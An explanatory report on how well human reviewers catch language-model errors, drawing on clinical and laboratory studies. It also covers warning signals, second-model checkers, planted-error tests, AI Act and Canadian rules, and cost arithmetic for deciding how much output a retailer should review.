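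The formula assumes that every correction is right. If reviewers sometimes replace one error with another, d should count only the successful repairs. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true. In the example with a 2% error rate, review reduces accuracy but still reduces total harm if the average error it removes is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the average error it introduces. A false promise of a refund may well harm the retailer more than a reply that an overcautious employee has made needlessly vague. Finally, the formula treats the three rates as independent, but d probably falls as p falls, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens.

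Much depends on whether the reviewer has anything to check against. A reviewer who looks up each citation in a court database will rarely strike out a genuine one, so review helps however good the model is. A reviewer who relies on a feeling that a paragraph sounds wrong will reject correct material much more often.

### Experts who keep their own answer

Deferring too little to an AI system can do as much harm as deferring too much. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI system, again not a language model, for identifying a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The system recognised every severe case that independent experts had confirmed. Cardiologists on their own misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, in a sample that the researchers had selected for the study. Seeing the AI's assessment changed the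 cardiologists' reports little, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs the least. With the AI's assessment, the cardiologists did report faster and agree with each other more often.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found, in a trial of 50 physicians, that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked with conventional references, so those with access to it missed most of the benefit it could have given them. In a later trial with 92 doctors, those who worked with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and the chatbot alone did better than doctors without it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The doctors in this trial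 benefited more from the chatbot, but on average their oversight did not improve on what it could do without them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person lowered the result when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

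The pattern fits the formula. A person who is better than the AI at a task can usually tell which of its answers are wrong, so d is high and w is low, but a person who is worse can't tell, so each intervention could help or hurt. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so very few involved anything like a current language model. If models have overtaken people at more tasks since then, the meta-analysis gives reason to expect that the combination now loses more often.

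### How far the experiments carry over

Defenders of human review have good reasons to doubt that these results apply to an ordinary office. The most obvious is that errors were far more common in the experiments than they are in real work. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time. It is sensible to trust a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, and the same habit looks foolish in these experiments only because the researchers added so many errors.

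Researchers have to make errors more common than they would naturally be in order to study them. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in Pakistan worked through 132 cases between them. At a natural error rate of 2%, fewer than three of those cases would have contained a mistake, too few to measure anything. The drop in overall scores therefore doesn't show how much harm to expect at work. Frequent errors are less of a problem for the catch rates, because people who keep running into errors should become more suspicious. Schlicker's participants met ten wrong suggestions in a row and still went along with about four in ten. When errors are rare, reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them.

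Planted errors could also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* avoided this problem by studying mistakes the AI made on its own. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which physicians could see it. In 29 of those 51, or 57%, the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Some of these physicians would probably have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. When the researchers ran the AI in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it, the physician made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases, or 40%.

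A good part of the agreement was therefore not due to deference. Doctors tend to get wrong the same cases that a model gets wrong. The remaining gap of about 16 points was not statistically significant, and with so few cases the true effect could be large or nil. The result should still concern anyone who treats a human reviewer as an independent check. Two checks that fail on the same cases give much less protection than their separate error rates suggest, even if the reviewer never looks at the model's answer.

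Another objection is that the tasks are short and strange. Participants had minutes, no colleague to ask and no patient in front of them, whereas a radiologist at work can call the referring doctor and a consultant has weeks. But the experiments also leave out fatigue, boredom and a queue of other work, all of which would make reviewers worse. Nobody has shown which of these influences is stronger, so reviewers may catch more or fewer mistakes at work than in the experiments.

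The most convincing evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes comes from experts doing familiar work. In the skin study, laypeople became about 13% more accurate when the AI was right and gave a fluent explanation, and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a persuasive explanation, Columbia DBMI reports, while medical students fell in between. Xu attributes the difference to experts checking the AI's explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

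*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they said they trusted those less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI and relied on it more when it was right. Experience also protected the mammogram readers, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise helps most when the expert could have done the task unaided, so a company that uses a language model because nobody on its staff knows the subject lacks this protection.

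### Where review helped

Clear successes are rarer in this literature than failures, perhaps because failures are more interesting to publish. One success comes from an economics study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, in which Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had teams of AI agents carry out complete research projects on four datasets, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for separating cause from coincidence, and finally publication.

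Three experts found critical failures, such as impossible questions, broken calculations or invented references, in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the interrupted ones. The improvement was greatest on a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Very little has been published about those registers, so the model's training data probably included little about them.

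The human reviewers may not explain all of the improvement in the supervised runs, because those runs also used fixed software for the data and statistics, while in the others the model wrote its own code. A smaller test of 80 runs suggests that the software and the human approvals each helped separately. A run could also end because a person refused to approve it, which keeps a bad paper out of circulation without producing a good one. The experts still found the causal reasoning unconvincing in 35% of the supervised runs.

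People in this arrangement made a different kind of decision from an employee who approves 300 replies a day. They made three decisions per project, each before the later results were known and each on a question that an economist could be expected to judge better than the model. Zhu and colleagues tested the arrangement as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show which of these features accounted for the result. They also did not measure how long people spent on each approval or how much different reviewers would have disagreed.

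Review also helps more when people check the outputs most likely to be wrong, because p in the formula is then the error rate among the reviewed outputs, which can be much higher than the model's overall rate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The calculation doesn't test how well people review the cases sent to them.

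### The false-assurance argument

If reviewers often miss errors, requiring a reviewer might make matters worse. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't do the job the policies give them. And because the policies appear to solve the problem, they make it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency's leaders can then blame the reviewer, who never had much chance of preventing it.

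Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019. They showed online workers descriptions of criminal defendants and asked them to predict whether each, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some of the workers also saw the prediction of a statistical risk tool. Workers predicted more accurately with the tool than without it, but less accurately than the tool did alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate either they or the tool had been. They also introduced a bias of their own, because seeing the tool's score tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones.

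The experiment used online workers, whereas a judge sees the defendant, hears from lawyers and has to give reasons. A risk score is a forecast, so nobody can verify it when the decision is made. A reviewer who can compare a summary with the original contract is much more likely to catch a mistake. The experiment therefore supports Green's argument most strongly for the kind of decision that the law treats as high-risk, where the reviewer must second-guess a prediction about a person, as in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. It gives less reason to worry about someone who checks a newsletter for wrong prices.

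Incentives can widen the gap between the policy and what people do. Under Article 14, an overseer should be free to disregard the system's output. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disregard AI output could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the AI.

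Defenders of oversight rules can answer that reviewers were never meant only to catch single errors. A reviewer can also hear an applicant's objection, notice that a tool is being used for something it wasn't meant to do, or switch it off. The experiments on catch rates don't measure these things. A rule that failed to prevent most errors might also still prevent the worst ones, if people notice those. Both points are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than the one a company makes when it tells customers that a person checks every answer.

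Before the public approves or rejects an agency's plan, Green wants the agency to show that the tool is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers. Under his approach, the furniture retailer would test whether its recruiters can recognise a bad ranking before they use the hiring tool on real applicants, and it wouldn't use the tool if they can't.

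## What makes a human reviewer more effective?

If the furniture retailer's recruiters can't recognise a bad ranking, the retailer can try to help them improve before giving up the hiring tool. In the puzzle experiments, it helped to pay people for accuracy and tell them immediately whether they were right. The evidence is mixed on having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Other common remedies change what the reviewer sees, who else checks the output, or how much time and practice the reviewer gets.

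### Warning signals on doubtful outputs

A reviewer who gives every output equal attention spends most of that attention on correct outputs. A warning signal directs the reviewer to the outputs most likely to be wrong, so it depends on a rating that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

The most direct test is a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. Assessors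 scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 had also produced the recommendation it was rating.

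The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be small, since the lower end of the interval is 1.4 points. Physicians in the signalled group received both cues, so it is unclear whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure helped. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain could come from physicians following the correct recommendations more closely rather than from rejecting the flawed ones.

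The planted errors may have made the light look better than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 had not made those errors itself, so it had a fair chance of rating them as doubtful, but it might rate its own mistakes with high confidence. If all three models make the same mistake, the light turns green on a wrong recommendation, and the physician has more reason to accept it than without any light. Averaging can also hide one model's low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, two models are 100% confident and the third is 50% confident. The average is 83%, which gives the same orange light as three ratings of 95%.

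Uncertainty signals helped laypeople less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty, either for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. None was more accurate than a fourth group that saw no uncertainty. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without them, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check. The uncertainty ratings came from the small model that had written the answers, and a model's confidence in its own answers is often too high when they are wrong.

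People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was right. One person assumed that a high score meant the system had already verified the answer, so it didn't need checking. In the group's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had only small effects on how accurate an answer seemed. A company could avoid some of the confusion by replacing "70% confident" with an instruction such as "compare the return period with the policy". The reviewer would then know what to do next, which is hard to work out from a score of 70% on ten answers because it doesn't show which three are wrong.

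### Sources beside each claim

When a claim has a source next to it, the reviewer can check the claim against the source instead of judging whether it sounds right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from a model that searches guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

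Most of those 23 reversals happened when a citation seemed to support the model's mistake. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no citation supporting the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought there was one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so difficult questions may explain part of the gap. Trusting a supportive citation was also sensible on average, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found one and 66% of the others.

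Chanda and colleagues blame passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. A retailer's assistant could do the same thing by promising sixty days for returns and linking to a returns page that says thirty. The link would look like proof to anyone who didn't read the page. It would help if the software quoted the exact sentence the claim depends on and the reviewer had to confirm that it supports the claim.

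### Evidence gathered independently of the model

After a model reaches a wrong answer, it may cite whatever evidence supports that answer, so reviewers are safer with evidence from another source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a keyword search, and the third had a language model's explanation. The rejection rates below are calculated from the published averages.

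| What the reviewer saw | Time per fact | Wrong facts rejected | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | about 41% | about 2% |

Explanations saved reviewers the most time, but reviewers who read them also missed the most errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, and a neutral explanation might mislead less. If 50 of 1,000 facts were wrong and these rates held, reviewers with paragraphs would reject about 40 wrong facts and 150 correct ones, while reviewers with explanations would reject about 20 wrong facts and 20 correct ones. Rejecting more correct facts wastes time if a colleague looks up each rejected fact, but it introduces errors if the reviewer rewrites the fact from memory.

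*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at Google DeepMind, where people fact-checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences where an AI checker had the lowest confidence, people were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% of the time when they saw the checker's search results and quotations. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so the benefit largely disappeared. The AI chose the quotations, so they were less independent than a keyword search, but people could still draw their own conclusions from them.

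Explanations do help some experts. In a study of 101 radiologists in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The reason may be that, as *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues, an explanation is useful only if the reader can use it to verify the answer. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, whereas someone who has only a fluent paragraph about an article they haven't read has nothing to compare it with.

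### A second model as checker

A second model can read every output at little cost and without fatigue. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a model whose ratings of answers to surgery patients' questions came close to physicians' ratings. However, two models often make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. If each of two models accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

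share of false claims that both accept = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, which the group measured in models' written answers, this rises to 3.25%, more than three times as often.

Buying the checker from a different developer helped little. When the group read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different families of models lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the group read the same activity in another way. A buyer should therefore care more about the checker's accuracy than about who made it.

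Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes, so the three ratings behind the physicians' traffic light may not amount to three independent opinions.

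A checker is more useful if it has information that the first model lacked. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares an answer with a set of guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims. That is 75%, so a company with a threshold of 85% would send the answer to a person. Asking the same model the same question ten times is cheaper, but can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

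A company can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask both models whether a statement is true and whether its opposite is true, for example that customers can return a sofa after forty days and that they can't. If both models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. But the check misses the error if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

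### A second person

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs. If they work independently and either can stop an output, together they catch 84% of errors and wrongly flag nearly 4% of correct outputs. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, they catch 78% of errors.

In the Google DeepMind study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six was right 80.6% of the time. Few companies would pay five people to check a sentence for that gain, though some might for a contract. The raters also worked separately, whereas in an office the second reviewer often sees the first one's signature, and each may assume the other has read carefully. A company that pays for two reviewers should hide the first decision from the second and send disagreements to someone else.

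### Protected time and limits on volume

High workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely in medical decisions, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The experiments on language models are less clear, since people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as people given unlimited time. The evidence that reviewers need some minimum time is stronger than the evidence that extra time makes them more sceptical.

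CSIRO's timings give a rough idea of that minimum. At 33 seconds per fact, an employee who approves 300 replies a day, each with five facts to check, would need about 14 hours. In eight hours without breaks, they could check about 175 replies. The participants were laypeople reading unfamiliar articles. A support agent who knows the returns policy would be faster, but probably not fast enough to check 300 replies a day.

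Managers tend to set such numbers before anybody has timed a review. The consultancy BCG recommends including review time in the business case for a new system, so that staff don't have to choose between checking properly and meeting an efficiency target. It is better for a company to find out before buying a system whether it still saves money with review included. A limit on volume can also fail, because a reviewer with spare time may approve the day's outputs quickly and go on to other work.

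### Training and practice

General training about AI has a poor record of protecting reviewers from flawed advice on its own. According to Akhtar (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial first took a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs. Flawed advice could still mislead them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes an exercise for medical students, notes that research on automation bias in early medical training is still limited.

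Practice at the task itself looks more promising. Between the first and last rounds of the Google DeepMind study, the accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, a bigger gain than the majority vote had produced in the first round. Some of the improvement may be due to weaker raters dropping out. By the last round, the quotations that had helped earlier no longer made a difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A company that designs an interface for new reviewers should test it again once they have experience.

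Useful practice for a support agent would probably mean correcting the assistant's past mistakes about returns and deliveries, then seeing the right answer. A lecture on how language models work is easier to organise and may well satisfy the AI Act's duty on AI literacy, but it gives the agent no practice at correcting mistakes.

### How to measure a reviewer

A low override rate can't tell a company whether the model is good or the reviewer is hardly reading. In each of these invented cases, the reviewer changes 10 outputs in every 1,000:

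| Case | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert reviewer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor model, reviewer half asleep | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Average model, reviewer who guesses | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

BCG suggests comparing the rate at which reviewers reject outputs with the error rate found in testing. If 20% of outputs were wrong in testing and reviewers flag only 5%, the reviewers are missing most of the errors, unless the model has improved since. But matching rates don't show that reviewers are finding the errors, because a reviewer who flagged 20% of outputs at random would also match the expected rate.

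A planted-error test avoids the problem because the company knows which outputs are wrong. The retailer could take 50 correct replies, change the return period in some and leave out a condition in others, and mix them into several weeks of ordinary work. The software must keep these replies from reaching customers even if the reviewer approves them. The errors should resemble the model's real ones. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by style.

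If the reviewer catches 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60%. Fifty errors is a small sample, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here c is 0.6, n is 50 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so the range is about 46% to 72%. A colleague who catches 35 of 50 may be no better. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

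The retailer must also count correct replies that the reviewer made wrong. Somebody who knows the policy well could recheck 400 replies that were correct before review. If the reviewer made eight of them wrong, the wrong-override rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 2% wrong-override rate improves accuracy only if the model gets more than about 3% of its replies wrong.

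BCG recommends telling reviewers when they miss a planted error, which gives them the quick feedback that ordinary work lacks. It also warns that too many planted errors waste time and too few have little effect. Reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, which would make a single announced test overstate the catch rate. If the testing is permanent, the extra alertness is part of the benefit. Results should be kept separate for each type of error, because a reviewer who catches nearly every wrong price may miss most omissions.

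### Testing compliance: checklists or experiments?

An auditor who has to decide whether a company's oversight meets Article 14 of the AI Act faces the same problem on a larger scale. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, the auditor confirms, for instance, that the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and correct them properly.

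Checklists cost little, auditors already know how to use them, and small companies can find out in advance what they have to do. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear requirements, small companies may avoid AI altogether, while others could present almost any arrangement as compliant. But a company can meet every item on a checklist with reviewers who catch almost nothing, and the physicians in the 2025 trial would have met the item on training.

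Experiments measure the outcome the law is trying to achieve, but they require staff who can design a study. The results may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after the vendor updates the model, and nobody has settled how often a company would have to repeat the experiments. For some risks, such as unfairness, there is no agreed right answer to score against because definitions of fairness conflict.

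Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For high-risk systems whose errors can be verified, I would run the experiment by default, because a checklist will nearly always leave doubt about whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a test with planted errors takes a few days of work. For low-risk uses, the checklist is probably enough.

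The test also has to match the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a person taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve more than either could alone. Planted errors test only detection. A company that relies on people to take over needs a drill in which the system stops without warning, and one that claims people and the model do better together has to compare their joint results with the model's alone. To test oversight of bias in its hiring tool, the retailer would have to plant a skewed pattern across several hundred applications and see whether the head of recruitment finds it in the quarterly totals.

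## How do organisations decide what to check, and what do they do in practice?

A company that has tested its reviewers knows roughly what share of errors they catch, but it still has to decide which outputs they should read. The law sets a minimum for only a few uses. In a workable procedure, the company lists everything it uses language models for, sorts the uses by risk, and chooses how much to review for each. It then names reviewers who can stop the system, keeps logs, and uses the errors reviewers find to improve the system.

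### Listing and sorting the uses

The list should have one entry per use rather than one per tool, because the same assistant may draft a newsletter and shortlist job applicants. Purchase records are a poor place to start because they miss free tools. Almost half of the employees in a 2025 survey admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to free public tools, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. A manager who asks staff what they use, and promises not to punish them for the answer, will probably get a longer and more accurate list.

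For each use, the company then asks how much harm a wrong output could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily somebody would notice the mistake.

Canada's federal government has turned the first two questions into rules for software that makes or supports decisions about its clients. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, each system falls into one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is often permanent. In April 2024, the directive allowed software to make decisions at the two lower levels without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at the two upper levels. The directive applies even when a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the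 Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

Departments work out the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire in which 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. A score above 50% puts a system at Level III or IV. Another 41 questions are about precautions, such as consultation and data checks, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these reduces its risk score by 15%. A system with 88 risk points would score 52%, which is Level III. With the reduction it would score 44%, which is Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

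Precautions deserve some credit, but they don't make a wrong decision easier to reverse. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option, so they can get a lower risk score by knowing less about their systems. A company that borrows the method should count an unknown risk as high.

The company also needs to know who could see an error. People who attended a meeting will notice most mistakes in its minutes. A customer can't tell that a reply gives the wrong return period, but an employee with the policy open can. Nobody can see a skewed ranking in a single CV. For the furniture retailer, the sorted list might look like this:

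| Use | Harm if wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Who could see the error? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of internal meetings | Small | Yes | Anyone who was there | None |
| Product descriptions | Moderate | Mostly, by correcting the page | Software that compares sizes and prices with the product database | Exceptions only |
| Replies about deliveries and returns | Moderate | Usually, at the cost of a refund | An employee with the policy open | The riskiest replies, plus a random sample of the rest |
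| Instructions for fixing wardrobes to walls | Serious injury | No | A qualified fitter | Every output |
| Ranking of job applicants | A lost job | Rarely | Nobody, from a single CV | A person decides every case, and somebody checks the totals |

How much an organisation should check depends on how much harm an error could do and whether it could be undone. When choosing which kind of check to pay for, the organisation should consider how easily a reviewer could spot the error. If the retailer employs no qualified fitter, paying someone to read every wardrobe instruction would not make anyone safer, so it should print the manufacturer's instructions instead.

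Reviewing only exceptions works if something reliably identifies them. Software can reliably flag a description that makes a sofa ten centimetres longer than the database does, but not one that makes a scratchy fabric sound soft, so somebody should still read a few of the descriptions that pass.

### When is it worth checking everything?

Suppose the retailer's assistant writes 10,000 replies a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A check takes three minutes, and an employee's time costs €60 an hour. Checking every reply takes 500 hours, the work of more than three full-time employees, and costs €30,000. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they catch 120, at a cost of €250 per error caught.

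The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the riskiest fifth of replies, mostly those about returns and refunds, contains 70% of the errors. Checking only those 2,000 replies takes 100 hours and costs €6,000. Reviewers catch 84 of the 140 errors in them, at about €71 per error caught. But 116 wrong replies reach customers, compared with 80 when reviewers check every reply.

Checking the other 8,000 replies would cost the retailer another €24,000 and catch another 36 errors, or about €667 per error caught. Full review is therefore worth the money only if an average error among those replies does more than €667 of harm, including harm to customers. The table adds the cost of review to the cost of the errors that reviewers miss.

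| Average harm per wrong reply | No review | Riskiest fifth | Every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | **€10,000** | €11,800 | €34,000 |
| €300 | €60,000 | **€40,800** | €54,000 |
| €1,000 | €200,000 | €122,000 | **€110,000** |

A wrong delivery date probably costs a furniture shop less than €71, so by this arithmetic nobody should check replies that contain only a delivery date. If the shop also sold fitted kitchens and the model drafted binding quotations, one wrong digit could easily cost more than €667, and checking everything would be right.

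An average can also hide rare but severe harm. If one in every hundred missed errors led to an injury costing €100,000, that alone would add €1,000 to the average harm per error and justify full review. Moving the dangerous replies into the group that reviewers always check would be cheaper, but only if the retailer can identify them in advance. If it can't, full review is safer, though it costs more.

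The calculation overstates the benefit of full review because it leaves out the correct replies that reviewers make wrong. Suppose reviewers introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct replies they read. Checking everything would then add 49 errors and leave 129 wrong replies in total, while checking the riskiest fifth would add about nine and leave about 125. The retailer would pay an extra €24,000 a month for full review and get a slightly worse result. Full review leaves fewer errors only if reviewers introduce errors into less than about 0.45% of the correct replies they read.

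Reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of the errors in the other 8,000 replies, where only 0.75% are wrong, compared with 7% in the riskiest fifth. If they caught 30% of them, each extra error caught would cost about €1,333.

### What a clean sample shows

The retailer is assuming that a fifth of the replies contains 70% of the errors, and it has to test this by checking a random sample of the other replies. Managers often read a few dozen outputs, find nothing wrong and conclude that the system works. But if 2% of outputs contain errors, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors 36% of the time.

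A larger sample gives a more useful limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random replies are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So after 300 checks without an error, the retailer can be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, which would still allow 100 wrong replies in 10,000. Dividing three by the number of checks approximates this limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, the retailer would need 3,000 checks without an error, which would cost €9,000 at three minutes each.

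This arithmetic assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 replies is compatible with an error rate of nearly 1.7%. It therefore makes sense to give the sample to the best reviewers and allow them more than three minutes per reply. The retailer also has to start counting again when the vendor changes the model, because 300 correct replies from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

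Checking a random sample does little to protect individual customers. If 200 of the 10,000 replies are wrong, a random 300 will contain about six of them, and the other 194 will go out unchecked. Sampling is useful because it can show that something has changed. The retailer expects 60 errors among the 8,000 low-risk replies, so a random 300 of those should contain two or three. If the sample contains ten, the 8,000 probably contain more than 200. Either the model has got worse or the retailer has been choosing the wrong fifth of replies to check.

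### Stopping the system, keeping logs and fixing the cause

Every use on the list needs a named person who can stop it, and a deputy for when that person is away. An employee who has to defend the decision on the spot may hesitate, so it helps to agree beforehand what justifies stopping. In the retailer's example, reviewers catch about four errors on an ordinary working day. The retailer could let any reviewer send replies back to staff without asking permission once reviewers have caught ten errors of the same kind in a day.

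That power is of little use if no staff are left who can answer customers. The opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let experienced employees go and then hired them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that had replaced them. It also cites reports that several contractors who grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company that gives reviewers too much to read may therefore have AI checking AI output without knowing it.

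The log should record the draft, the final text, the model version, the documents the model used, the reviewer's name and how long the reviewer spent. EU law requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. The retailer should also set a date for deleting its logs, because they contain customers' personal data.

Somebody has to read the log and act on it. If 50 of the 84 errors reviewers catch in a month come from one outdated help page, correcting the page stops those errors from recurring, whereas reviewers would catch only some of them each month. Banks already assign this kind of work through a structure called the three lines of defence. Usually, the staff who run a process check it first, a separate risk department checks their work, and internal auditors check both. Ali Shah, who leads work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said in a February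 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that banks are adapting this structure to generative AI and that firms in retail, media and telecommunications can borrow from it.

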